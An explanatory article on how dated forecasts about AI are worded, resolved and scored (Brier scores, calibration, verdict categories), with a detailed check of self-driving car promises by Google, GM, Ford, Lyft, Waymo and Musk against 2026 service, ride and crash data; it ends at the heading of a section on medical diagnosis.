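# How well people have predicted when AI would solve particular scientific and social problems

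## How a dated forecast is stated, resolved and scored

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do what people need intelligence to do. Since the field began in the 1950s, scientists, company heads and professional forecasters have predicted dates by which AI would drive cars, read medical scans, design drugs, find new materials or prove theorems. Many of those dates have passed, so we can check the predictions. Governments and investors now plan around forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and the record on narrower problems is one of the few tests of how well people foresee this technology. Here, an optimist is someone who expects AI progress sooner than most contemporaries do, and a pessimist is someone who expects it later, regardless of whether they think AI will turn out well.

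A vaguely worded forecast can be hard to check even when the facts are known. Suppose that in March 2020 the head of a translation company tells a newspaper that "by 2025, AI will be interpreting in our courts." By the end of 2025, a program has passed the court interpreters' examination in a university's test. Two district courts use the company's headset, which runs the program, for hearings about parking fines, with a human interpreter listening in. Every other court in the country still hires human interpreters. The company head calls her forecast a success and a critic calls it a failure, though they agree on every fact. They can disagree because she never specified which courts or hearings she meant, how much human help was allowed, or whether "by 2025" meant by the first day of that year or the last.

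### What makes a forecast checkable

A dated forecast is a public statement that a named event will or will not happen by a named date. Its horizon is the time from the statement to the deadline, and its resolution is the decision, made after the deadline, on whether the event happened. To make that decision possible, the speaker has to specify the event, the date, the place, the conditions, and who or what will judge the outcome. For example, the company head could have said that by 31 December 2025, at least half of the country's criminal courts would hold hearings with AI interpretation and no human interpreter present, according to the justice ministry's yearly statistics. Even people who dislike each other could agree on whether that forecast came true.

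People who run forecasting platforms have learned to insist on precise wording. Metaculus is a website where thousands of people put probabilities on future events. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, name an authoritative source, think through borderline cases and state what happens if the source stops publishing. The guidelines also recommend a test from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, which is whether a clairvoyant could tell you definitively if the event occurred. The remark about the courts fails this test, because a clairvoyant who saw the headset and the parking fines would still have to ask what the speaker meant. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also requires absolute dates, which rules out "within five years" because the deadline moves each time someone reprints the phrase. The checklist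 also asks whether the platform's staff or an outside party will have sole authority over the resolution, which would stop the company head in the invented case from judging her own forecast.

Careful wording reduces disputes but doesn't end them. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat. The bet specified a maximum menu price, but the parties still needed an arbiter near the end of 2021 because they hadn't defined "regularly" or "restaurant". Missing data can also prevent a question from being resolved. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert resolve 100 machine-written questions by hand. The expert threw out three because the necessary data did not exist, in one case because a US government shutdown had halted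 its collection. Bosse and colleagues put the historical rate of annulled questions on Metaculus at about 8%. Moderators had vetted those questions, so the rate is likely to be higher for forecasts taken from remarks in interviews.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to score. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked at the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and reported that he could learn little from it. Many were too vague to judge. Others were precise, but the statistics needed to settle them were missing or contradictory by the time they came due.

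### Capability, product, adoption

Much of the quarrel over the court forecast comes from the word "interpreting", which covers three different achievements. AI reaches the capability threshold when a system can do the task in a test, the product threshold when a working version is available, and the adoption threshold when that version is widely used with the promised effect. In 2025, "AI can do the work of court interpreters" was true at the capability threshold, since the program had passed the examination, but not at the adoption threshold, since nearly all courts still hired interpreters. The product threshold is arguable, because customers could buy the headset but the courts that bought it did not trust it on its own.

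These thresholds simplify a scheme that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sets out in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on his work with Sayash Kapoor. He separates four stages: methods and capabilities, products and applications, early adoption, and adaptation, meaning changes in how organisations and institutions work. Benchmarks, which are standard tests, measure capabilities. Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a tool, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure adaptation. Adoption as defined above covers the last two stages.

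Narayanan gives two reasons why a result at one threshold is weak evidence about the next. A system may often succeed at a task without being reliable, and a test may measure something other than the job. AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but answering exam questions is not what lawyers do at work. Measures of adoption also disagree. Narayanan cites one estimate that 40% of US adults use generative AI and another that it is used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Whether a forecast of "widespread use" is scored as correct could therefore depend on which measure is used.

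Narayanan and Kapoor use their scheme to argue that AI's effects will arrive slowly, over decades. One can reject that conclusion and keep the three thresholds, since the definitions allow a technology to pass all of them in a year. Their worry about measurement is harder to dismiss. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that much of the effort spent on prediction is misdirected while the predictions can't be resolved. It adds that people may not know, even afterwards, whether anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a system with roughly human breadth.

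The fair way to grade a forecast is to take the threshold from the forecaster's own words and, where they fit more than one threshold, to give a verdict at each. Otherwise the verdict depends on the grader's sympathies, since a supporter of an optimistic forecaster can cite an exam result while an opponent can demand evidence from courtrooms.

### Dates without probabilities

The company head made a point forecast, which names a date and gives no probability. If she had said "there is a 70% chance that half the courts will do this by the end of 2025", she would have made a probabilistic forecast, and a grader could score it by how close the probability was to the outcome.

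A bare date may mean the year the forecaster thought most likely, the year by which she gave even odds, the earliest year she thought possible, or a target for her engineers. This ambiguity matters because the best forecast under one scoring method can lose under another. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows this with a simulation in which three forecasters predict a volatile asset price each day. One knows the process that generates the prices and forecasts its true average, another always says 5, and the last always says 0.05. The informed forecaster has by far the lowest squared error. The one who always says 0.05 has a slightly lower absolute error than the informed forecaster (0.96 against 0.97), and the one who always says 5 has the lowest relative error. Gneiting concludes that scoring point forecasts is meaningful only if the forecasters knew the scoring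 method in advance or knew which quantity to report, such as the mean or the median.

Very few people who name dates for AI receive any such instruction. A grader can still count hits and measure how many years late each event came, but cannot measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the company head makes ten such forecasts and five come true on time, her calibration is perfect if she gave each event a 50% chance of happening by its date, but poor if she was 90% sure each time. Muehlhauser makes the same point about long-range forecasts in general, and adds that words such as "possibly" and "likely" do not help, because people use them for very different degrees of confidence.

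A forecast's direction affects when it can be resolved. A forecast that something will happen "by 2035" can be proved right at any time before the deadline, but it can be proved wrong only when 2035 is over. A forecast of "no earlier than 2035" can be proved wrong by an early breakthrough, but it can be proved right only once 2035 arrives, and it doesn't claim that the event will happen in 2036 or any other year. Suppose twenty people each predicted in 2020 that some event would happen by 2035, and four of the events have happened by the end of 2026. The hit rate among resolved forecasts is 100%, but this is meaningless because no miss was yet possible. A tally of resolved "no earlier than 2035" forecasts over the same period could contain only misses.

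Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, found this bias in question sets used to test AI systems. In one set, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, so knowing that they had been resolved was enough to infer the answer. They recommend using only questions for which every possible outcome could have been verified by the day the results are counted. For dated forecasts of AI, this means calculating hit rates only from forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

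### The Brier score and calibration

When forecasters do give probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed it for rain forecasts. In its common modern form it is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here N is the number of events, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who was certain and wrong every time scores 1.

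Suppose six of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 90% each time has a gap of 0.1 on the six that happened and 0.9 on the four that did not. The squares are 0.01 and 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The table compares this score with those of other forecasters who also give every event the same probability.

| Stated probability, each time | Penalty per event that happened (6) | Penalty per event that did not (4) | Brier score |
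|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecasters who gave every event a 100%, 90% or 60% chance all score six hits out of ten, because each thought all ten events more likely than not and six happened. The Brier score separates them, and it ranks the 100% and 90% forecasters below someone who answered 50% to everything.

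The same result holds for any probability. If an event has a true probability q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster cannot change the second term, which is 0.24 when q is 60%. The first term is zero only when p equals q. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this property to encourage honest forecasts. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that forecasters get the best expected score under such a rule by stating exactly what they believe. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His original formula adds up the squared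 gaps for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, and anyone comparing scores from different sources should check which scale they use.

Calibration is a narrower measure of whether events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. To check this, one sorts the forecasts into probability bands and compares each band with how often the events happened. Brier did this for 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, so the forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones, but they were overconfident. It rained only half the time when they put the chance at 80% or more.

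A forecaster can also be well calibrated and nearly useless. The one who said 60% ten times was perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts didn't show which events were more likely. Suppose a rival gives 80% to five of the events, of which four happen, and 40% to the other five, of which two happen. The rival is equally well calibrated but scores better, 0.20 instead of 0.24, for separating the more likely events from the less likely ones.

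Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so they need a baseline for comparison. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, so a person who knew only that could answer 30% to every question and expect a score of 0.21.

Judging a forecaster also requires many events. A forecaster who says 90% ten times and sees six events happen has probably been overconfident, since a result that poor would come up by chance only about once in eighty tries. Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes far more events. If the true chance is 70% each time, someone who says 60% scores worse by only 0.01 per event on average, while luck moves the difference on any single event by about 0.09. It therefore takes about 340 independent events for the gap to reach two standard errors from zero. Forecasts about AI are not independent, because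 one unexpected advance can settle a dozen of them together. Paleka and colleagues point out that this rewards gambling, since a contestant who bets everything on one view of the future will finish near the top or near the bottom, and has a better chance of first place than a calibrated rival.

### Verdicts

Most dated forecasts about AI don't include probabilities, so they are given a verdict instead of a score. Six verdicts are enough. The examples use the improved version of the court forecast, with its deadline of 31 December 2025, except where they vary it.

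| Verdict | When it applies | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The event happened as stated and on time, or a "no earlier than" date arrived without it | Half the criminal courts use AI alone by June 2025 |
| Met late | The event happened as stated, after the deadline | The courts reach half in August 2026 |
| Partly met | A substantial part of the statement came true on time | Half the courts use AI by the deadline, with a human interpreter present |
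| Missed | The deadline passed and the event had not happened by December 2026, or it happened before a "no earlier than" date | A tenth of the courts use AI in December 2026 |
| Still open | The deadline lies ahead and nothing has settled the matter | The same forecast with a deadline of 2030 |
| Undecidable | The wording or the evidence does not allow a verdict | The ministry never publishes the figures |

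A strict hit rate counts "met late" as a failure. It should still be listed separately, because a forecaster who was eight months off understood something that a forecaster whose event never happened did not. "Missed" is provisional, since a forecast with that label will change to "met late" if the event happens later, for example in 2027.

Metaculus separates undecidable questions into two kinds and scores neither. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. It is also wary of questions that could not realistically resolve "no". For example, a leaked memo could prove a prediction that a judge somewhere will secretly rely on AI by 2025, but no search could rule it out.

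"Partly met" is the grade that depends most on the grader's taste, so it should always come with a reason. Graders differ. Holden Karnofsky commissioned a review of old predictions by science fiction writers and gave his verdict in the title *The track record of futurists seems fine*. The programmer Dan Luu went through past predictions in detail and judged the record of futurists "overall quite bad" (*Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*).

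### Which forecasts to count

A forecast belongs in the record if it has a named speaker, an original source and a stated date. The name identifies whose judgement the outcome tests, so a forecast attributed only to "experts" doesn't qualify. The original source matters because conditions get lost in retelling, as when "could, if the courts agree" becomes "will". A forecast without a date can't be shown to have failed, because it might still come true later.

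The rule keeps out bad evidence, but it cannot make the remaining cases representative. Famous failures are easy to find because people enjoy repeating them, while few people repeat a modest forecast that came true on schedule. Partisans then select from the forecasts that are remembered. Muehlhauser observes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few predictions that look prescient, while skeptics list a few that failed badly. Karnofsky tried to avoid one version of the problem by choosing forecasters who were not famous simply for having been right.

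Selective quotation can greatly distort the apparent hit rate. Suppose 40 of 100 dated forecasts came true, and later writers quoted one in four of the failures but only one in ten of the successes. A collection of those quotations would contain 15 failures and 4 successes, a hit rate of 21% instead of 40%. Finding the base rate, meaning the share of all such forecasts that come true, requires a list made before the outcomes were known. Collected quotations can still show how forecasts go wrong, and at which threshold.

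## Promises about self-driving cars, checked against service on the road

Few AI forecasts are as easy to check as those about self-driving cars. Between 2012 and 2019, company heads told reporters and investors what year their cars would be in service, and sometimes how large their fleets would be. We can now check those promises against ride counts, vehicle registers and crash reports.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 the human does everything, and at level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. A level 2 car controls both, but a human must constantly watch the road. At level 3 the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no human backup within set places and conditions, and a level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. A robotaxi, meaning a ride-hailing car with no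 human driver or safety monitor on board, is level 4. The software that Tesla sells to car owners as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is level 2, despite its name.

A car reaches the capability threshold when it can complete ordinary trips with nobody ready to take the controls. A company reaches the product threshold when the public can buy such a trip or car. Adoption would mean self-driving cars do a large share of the driving and bring the promised benefits, above all fewer deaths.

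### What the companies promised

On 25 September 2012 California's governor signed a bill at Google's headquarters that allowed tests of driverless cars on the state's roads. Google co-founder Sergey Brin told the audience that they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people could experience the technology, according to the Mountain View Voice (2012). *California governor signs driverless cars bill* (Chea, 2012) reports that he also predicted at the event that autonomous vehicles would be commercially available within a decade.

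Both forecasts did fairly well. Google's project, which became a separate company called Waymo in 2016, began carrying members of the public around Phoenix in April 2017. That was within Brin's five years, though the cars had a safety driver at the wheel. In October 2020, two years before the decade was up, Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public there. "Commercially available" could also mean that people would be able to buy the car, and Brin did say that Google meant to work with carmakers. He was wrong if that is what he meant. He was franker about the technology than many who came after him, saying that the cars had gone only about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention and that this was "not good enough".

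The established carmakers fared worse. In August 2013 Nissan announced that it would have several commercially viable self-driving models ready by 2020. In August 2016 Ford said it intended to have a high-volume level 4 vehicle in ride sharing in 2021 (press release reproduced by Electrek, 2016). A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in the essay *The Third Transportation Revolution* that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years. Lyft sold its self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they both backed, in 2022.

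General Motors came closer than Ford before it gave up. In November 2017, it told investors that it would launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019 (Sage and Lienert, 2017, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars*). The Drive quoted GM's president, Dan Ammann, more fully, and he promised large-scale deployment "if we continue on our current rate of change". That condition makes the prediction hard to prove wrong, because GM could explain a missed date by saying that the rate of change had slowed.

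Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 and started carrying passengers in Phoenix and Austin at the end of that year. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had struck, and California suspended Cruise's permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In a statement reproduced by S&P Global, GM said Cruise had driven more than 5 million driverless miles and attributed the decision to the "considerable time and expense" of scaling up.

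Waymo made large promises too. In March 2018 it agreed to buy electric I-Pace cars from Jaguar. The carmaker's release (Jaguar Land Rover 2018) gave a figure of up to 20,000 cars in the first two years of production, serving a potential one million trips a day. Waymo (2018) gave the same numbers on its own site, but over "the next few years". Press reports at the time put the deliveries between 2020 and 2022. Read literally, "up to 20,000" sets no minimum, but nobody at the time took the announcement that way. A year later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors at Autonomy Day that "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road".

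| Made | Promise | Threshold | Deadline | Verdict, December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 | Google: people can experience self-driving cars | Capability | Sept 2017 | Partly met: public rides, with a safety driver | Mountain View Voice |
| Sept 2012 | Google: self-driving cars commercially available | Product | Sept 2022 | Met for taxi rides, missed for cars on sale | Chea |
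| Aug 2013 | Nissan: several self-driving models ready | Product | 2020 | Missed | Nissan's announcement |
| Aug 2016 | Ford: high-volume level 4 car in ride service | Product | 2021 | Missed | Electrek |
| Sept 2016 | Lyft: most rides in self-driving cars | Adoption | 2021 | Missed | Zimmer's essay |
| Nov 2017 | GM: robotaxi fleets in several dense cities, at large scale | Product and adoption | 2019 | Product met late, in 2022; large scale missed | Sage and Lienert; The Drive |
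| Mar 2018 | Waymo and Jaguar: 20,000 cars, a million trips a day | Adoption | About 2022 | Missed | Jaguar Land Rover |
| Apr 2019 | Tesla: over a million robotaxis | Adoption | 2020 | Missed | Musk at Autonomy Day |

Brin's ten-year forecast had the longest horizon in the table and required only that a product exist. Every promise about scale failed, usually by a wide margin. A general hit rate can't be estimated from promises this famous, but they suggest that forecasters were worse at predicting when a working service would become large than when a prototype would become a working service.

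### Musk's thirteen years of dates

Musk has probably put dates on self-driving more often than anyone else. In interviews and earnings calls from September 2013 to January 2026, he made at least 37 dated predictions about self-driving Teslas. The deadlines for 33 of them have passed. Two of those came true as stated, three came partly true, and 28 had not come true by the date he gave. That is a hit rate of 6%, or 15% if the partial successes count in full.

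Both clear successes were Tesla operations that Musk announced less than three months ahead. In June 2025 a Tesla drove about 15 miles from the factory to a customer's home with nobody on board, a day before the date he had named. In April 2026 Tesla began producing the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, at what Musk called a "very slow" pace. The partial successes were the 2015 release of Autopilot for highways, the 2022 general release of software that still needed a watchful driver, and the opening of Tesla's taxi service in Austin, Texas. Musk had promised an unsupervised paid service there by June 2025. The service opened that month with a safety monitor in the passenger seat of each car, and Tesla began removing the monitors the following January.

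The next table shows the time each prediction allowed, counted from the month of the statement to the last date that would fit it. Where Musk named only a year, that date is 31 December.

| Statements made in | Number | Median horizon | Longest horizon | Met | Partly met | Not met on time | Due end of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 9 | 24 months | 9 years | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
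| 2017–2019 | 7 | 13 months | 24 months | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2020–2023 | 8 | 6 months | 11 months | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2024–2026 | 13 | 8 months | 26 months | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

All but one of the 37 horizons were three years or shorter. The exception dates from October 2014, when Musk thought that by 2023 a person could fall asleep in a Tesla and wake up at the destination. By May 2017 he expected this in about two years, and in April 2025 he was "confident" of it in many US cities by the end of that year. The predicted date moved later by more than a decade, while the horizons stayed short and, if anything, shrank from two or three years at the start to a few months in the early 2020s.

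Musk gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate his calibration, but his wording gives a rough idea of it. In six of the 33 predictions he said he was confident or certain. In February 2019, for instance, he said that Teslas would be able to take a passenger from a parking lot to a destination without intervention that year, and added "That is not a question mark." None of the six predictions came true by its deadline. He has sometimes been more careful, and in July 2023 he said that he had been wrong before and might be wrong again.

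About 25 of the 28 failed predictions on this list of 33 depended on a Tesla driving safely with nobody ready to step in. They all failed while that remained out of reach, so they are not independent tests of optimistic forecasting. The clearest case is a drive across the United States without anyone touching the controls. Musk announced in October 2016 that it would happen by the end of 2017, repeated this in April 2017, and in February 2018 promised it within six months at most. Tesla had not demonstrated such a drive by any of these deadlines, so this one drive accounts for three of the failures.

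Statisticians have a standard formula for how much a set of related observations is worth. If n outcomes all have correlation ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about the average as this many independent ones:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the 33 outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to just under 2 independent outcomes. With a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to about 4.5. The true correlation is a guess because history ran only once, but any plausible value leaves only a handful of independent tests. The raw count also depends on how often people asked. Tesla holds an earnings call every quarter, and analysts often ask about self-driving.

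After missing several deadlines set a year or two ahead, Musk had good reason to allow more time in his next forecasts, but he did not. Readers should therefore heavily discount any new date he gives, but this list alone does not justify applying the same discount to other people's forecasts.

Tesla investors sued in February 2023, alleging that Musk had committed securities fraud by misleading them about when Teslas would drive themselves. In September 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", the legal term for optimism too vague for an investor to rely on. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could try again. The judge did not have to decide whether the forecasts were accurate. The ruling seems at odds with forecasts that named a year, and in some cases a number of cars, and so were specific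 enough to check.

### The promises due in December 2026

Four of the 37 predictions have a deadline at the end of December 2026. One of them, that the Cybercab would be in production in 2026, has already come true. The hit rate above excludes it because the other three are still open.

In April 2025 Musk predicted "millions of Teslas operating fully autonomously" in the second half of 2026. Three months later he said owners would be able to add their cars to Tesla's taxi network in 2026 (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*). In January 2026 he expected driverless Teslas in a quarter to a half of the United States and in dozens of major cities by the end of the year, pending regulatory approval.

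Tesla has all but conceded the first two. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that on the October 2026 call, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, estimated that unsupervised driving would arrive in customers' cars "somewhere around Q2 next year". Owners whose cars have an older onboard computer, which cannot support unsupervised driving, may have to wait longer. Shareholders had asked when these owners would learn whether they could have a free upgrade, but Tesla answered nine other questions and skipped that one.

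The third promise looks nearly as unlikely. In early December Tesla's unsupervised service covered eight metropolitan areas in two states, Texas and Florida. Even if it had covered every resident of both states, it would have reached only about a sixth of the US population. All three promises count as "still open" until the month ends, but each is very unlikely to be kept.

Tesla's goals for 2025 shrank as the deadline approached. In July Musk hoped to offer rides to half the US population by December. By October the goal was 8 to 10 metropolitan areas, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). At the end of the year Tesla served two, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. It reached nine in November 2026, but it would be generous to grade the October goal as met about eleven months late, because Nevada and Arizona, two of the three states mentioned in that goal, still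 had no Tesla service.

### Service on the road in late 2026

Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities at the start of September, and Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, counted 15 in October. The totals depend partly on whether San José counts separately from San Francisco.

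A launch date can be just as ambiguous. In September, Waymo began gradually admitting riders in San Diego and Tampa from a sign-up list. On 14 October, it announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in those cities, and in San Antonio, could now hail a car. Later that month, it added nearly 250 square miles across five of its markets within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026).

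Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relays Bloomberg figures that add up to at least 3,800 cars in September 2026, less than a fifth of the number of I-Paces promised in 2018. Herger's estimate of 4 million rides a month is probably too high, because it scales up from a figure of 1.4 million monthly rides for the San Francisco Bay Area, which is close to the official total for all of California. Waymo itself reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in October, or roughly 70,000 a day, compared with the million a day mentioned in the 2018 announcement.

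California's utilities regulator collects the best detailed numbers. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier. In July and August, weekly rides had averaged about 288,000, some 9% below June. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in May and started to bring them back at the end of July. Hubbard thinks this pause is the likely reason for the drop, though a growing service can also have a slow summer.

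From July to September, Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California, and 47.9% of those miles had no rider on board, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Total mileage rose 18% while rides fell 3%. Hubbard offers three explanations, which can't be separated using the data: the fleet was growing faster than demand, cars were driving around new territory before it opened, and routing was inefficient while the freeways were only partly available.

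People also still help the cars. Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped vehicles 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times for every 100 rides or once every 200 miles. The rate per mile did not change from the previous quarter, so the number of assists grew with the mileage. The figures don't include how many staff Waymo employs or how long each assist takes. Helping a stopped car remotely is quite different from working as a safety driver, and the service fits the definition of a robotaxi, but it depends on people more than the word "driverless" suggests.

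Removing the driver has not made robotaxi services profitable. Drivers account for an estimated 50 to 70% of the cost of ordinary ride-hailing, according to The Economist's *The trillion-dollar robotaxi race*, but it reported that every robotaxi company was losing money at the time, partly because the vehicles are so expensive.

Tesla's robotaxi service is much smaller than Waymo's but growing quickly. Its robotaxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a human on board by the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese report on Tesla's quarterly results. Waymo's cars covered about sixteen times that distance in California in the third quarter alone. Tesla operates without a supervisor in the car in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Its cars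 in the San Francisco Bay Area all have safety drivers, so they are not robotaxis in the sense used here.

By 4 December Texas had registered 1,958 Tesla robotaxis, of which 1,224 were Cybercabs. Tesla had overtaken Waymo in November, when Waymo had 1,297 vehicles registered. Registration only authorises a car to operate, so it is a poor guide to how many are carrying passengers. Herger relays city figures for September that show only about 500 Waymo cars in Texas.

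Fort Worth is the only city where Tesla runs driverless cars and Waymo does not, so together the two companies have taken robotaxis past the capability and product thresholds in parts of about 16 US cities. Robotaxis are far from adoption at a national scale. If California's share of Waymo's miles matches its share of rides, Waymo drives about 190 million miles a year nationwide. That is about 0.006% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

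### The promise of fewer deaths

Companies justified developing self-driving cars mainly on safety grounds. Brin said in 2012 that driving killed 40,000 people a year in the United States and that he expected self-driving cars to be "far safer" than human drivers, but he gave no date for a fall in deaths. When Waymo (2026) announced a $16 billion funding round in February 2026, one of its investors said the cars were "saving lives already". The investor has a financial interest in that claim, and a press release is not enough evidence for it.

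Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers in the same areas. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* was peer-reviewed and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They calculated Waymo's rates from federally required crash reports and the miles driven up to January 2025, and the human rates from crash data for similar vehicles on similar roads. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. At intersections, they had 96% fewer crashes between vehicles in which someone was hurt (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). The driverless cars did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven types of crash.

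Most of the researchers worked for Waymo, and the comparison was not an experiment. Human crash records are also incomplete because people don't report every collision, so the estimated advantage depends on how one corrects for unreported crashes. But the gap is large, and a study using a different method also found an advantage for Waymo. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024) used liability insurance claims, which take account of fault, unlike crash counts. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re conducted that study together, so it is not independent either.

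Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. Human drivers in the United States kill about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so they would on average cause fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that of humans. Waymo has now driven enough miles for a first comparison of fatal crashes, but the number of these crashes will be small for years. Both studies' results also apply only to Waymo. Tesla uses cameras without Waymo's laser sensors, and its 2 million driverless miles are far too few to compare serious injury rates.

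Hubbard reports 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters that the regulator has published in this form. The rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers because the regulator counts any contact, however slight, and nobody keeps such a record for them.

At the product threshold, the claim that self-driving cars would be safer holds for Waymo on the roads it has chosen. At the adoption threshold, the promised fall in deaths has not happened. About 34,000 people died on US roads in 2012 and about 39,000 in 2024. Robotaxis drive too few miles to have changed that total noticeably. Even if Waymo's 190 million yearly miles caused no deaths and each replaced a mile of average human driving, they would save two or three lives a year. The real saving would be smaller, because the cars drive some of those miles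 empty and replace no human driver.

### Forecasts that robotaxis would not come

A sceptic who gave each of Musk's 33 predictions a 10% chance would have a Brier score of 0.06, counting partial successes as failures. A believer who gave each one 80% would have scored 0.60, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The sceptic's good score was easy to get, because most of the predictions had horizons of under a year, and it is usually safe to bet on little changing over a few months. The same 10% on Brin's ten-year forecast, which came true, would have scored 0.81.

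Fewer sceptics than optimists have made dated predictions under their own names. In October 2024, after Musk had promised driverless service in Texas and California for the following year, Fortune (2024) quoted Seth Goldstein, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, as saying that Tesla could deploy a paid robotaxi service "on a small scale" in 2025 but probably not an extensive one. He was right to doubt an extensive service, but slightly too optimistic about a small one, because the small service Tesla opened in 2025 still had a person on board.

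Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, turned from optimist to sceptic when Ford gave up on Argo in 2022, saying that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off". His prediction can't be judged right or wrong because "a long way off" gives no date. The part about profit has held up better than the rest, since Waymo has built a substantial service in the meantime without making money.

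Predictions that computers would never be able to drive have done badly, though few included a date. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task very hard to reduce to rules. Within six years, Google's test cars were driving in city traffic. This record excludes an anonymous reader's comment under the 2012 *Mountain View Voice* report, which asked why anyone would fund something that "will never be as good as a human", because it has no named author or deadline. The same rule excludes many optimistic claims that gave no date.

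The more careful pessimists made predictions about level 5 cars, meaning cars that can drive themselves in every situation. Steven Shladover, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that such cars would not arrive until 2075. In 2022 the programmer Jeff Atwood bet fellow programmer John Carmack $10,000 that level 5 cars would not be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has also made dated, skeptical predictions about driverless cars, which he grades every year. Shladover's forecast and Atwood's bet are both still open. Waymo's service doesn't settle either, because its cars keep to areas that the company has chosen and prepared, which makes them level 4.

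## Promises about medical diagnosis, checked against hospitals and trials

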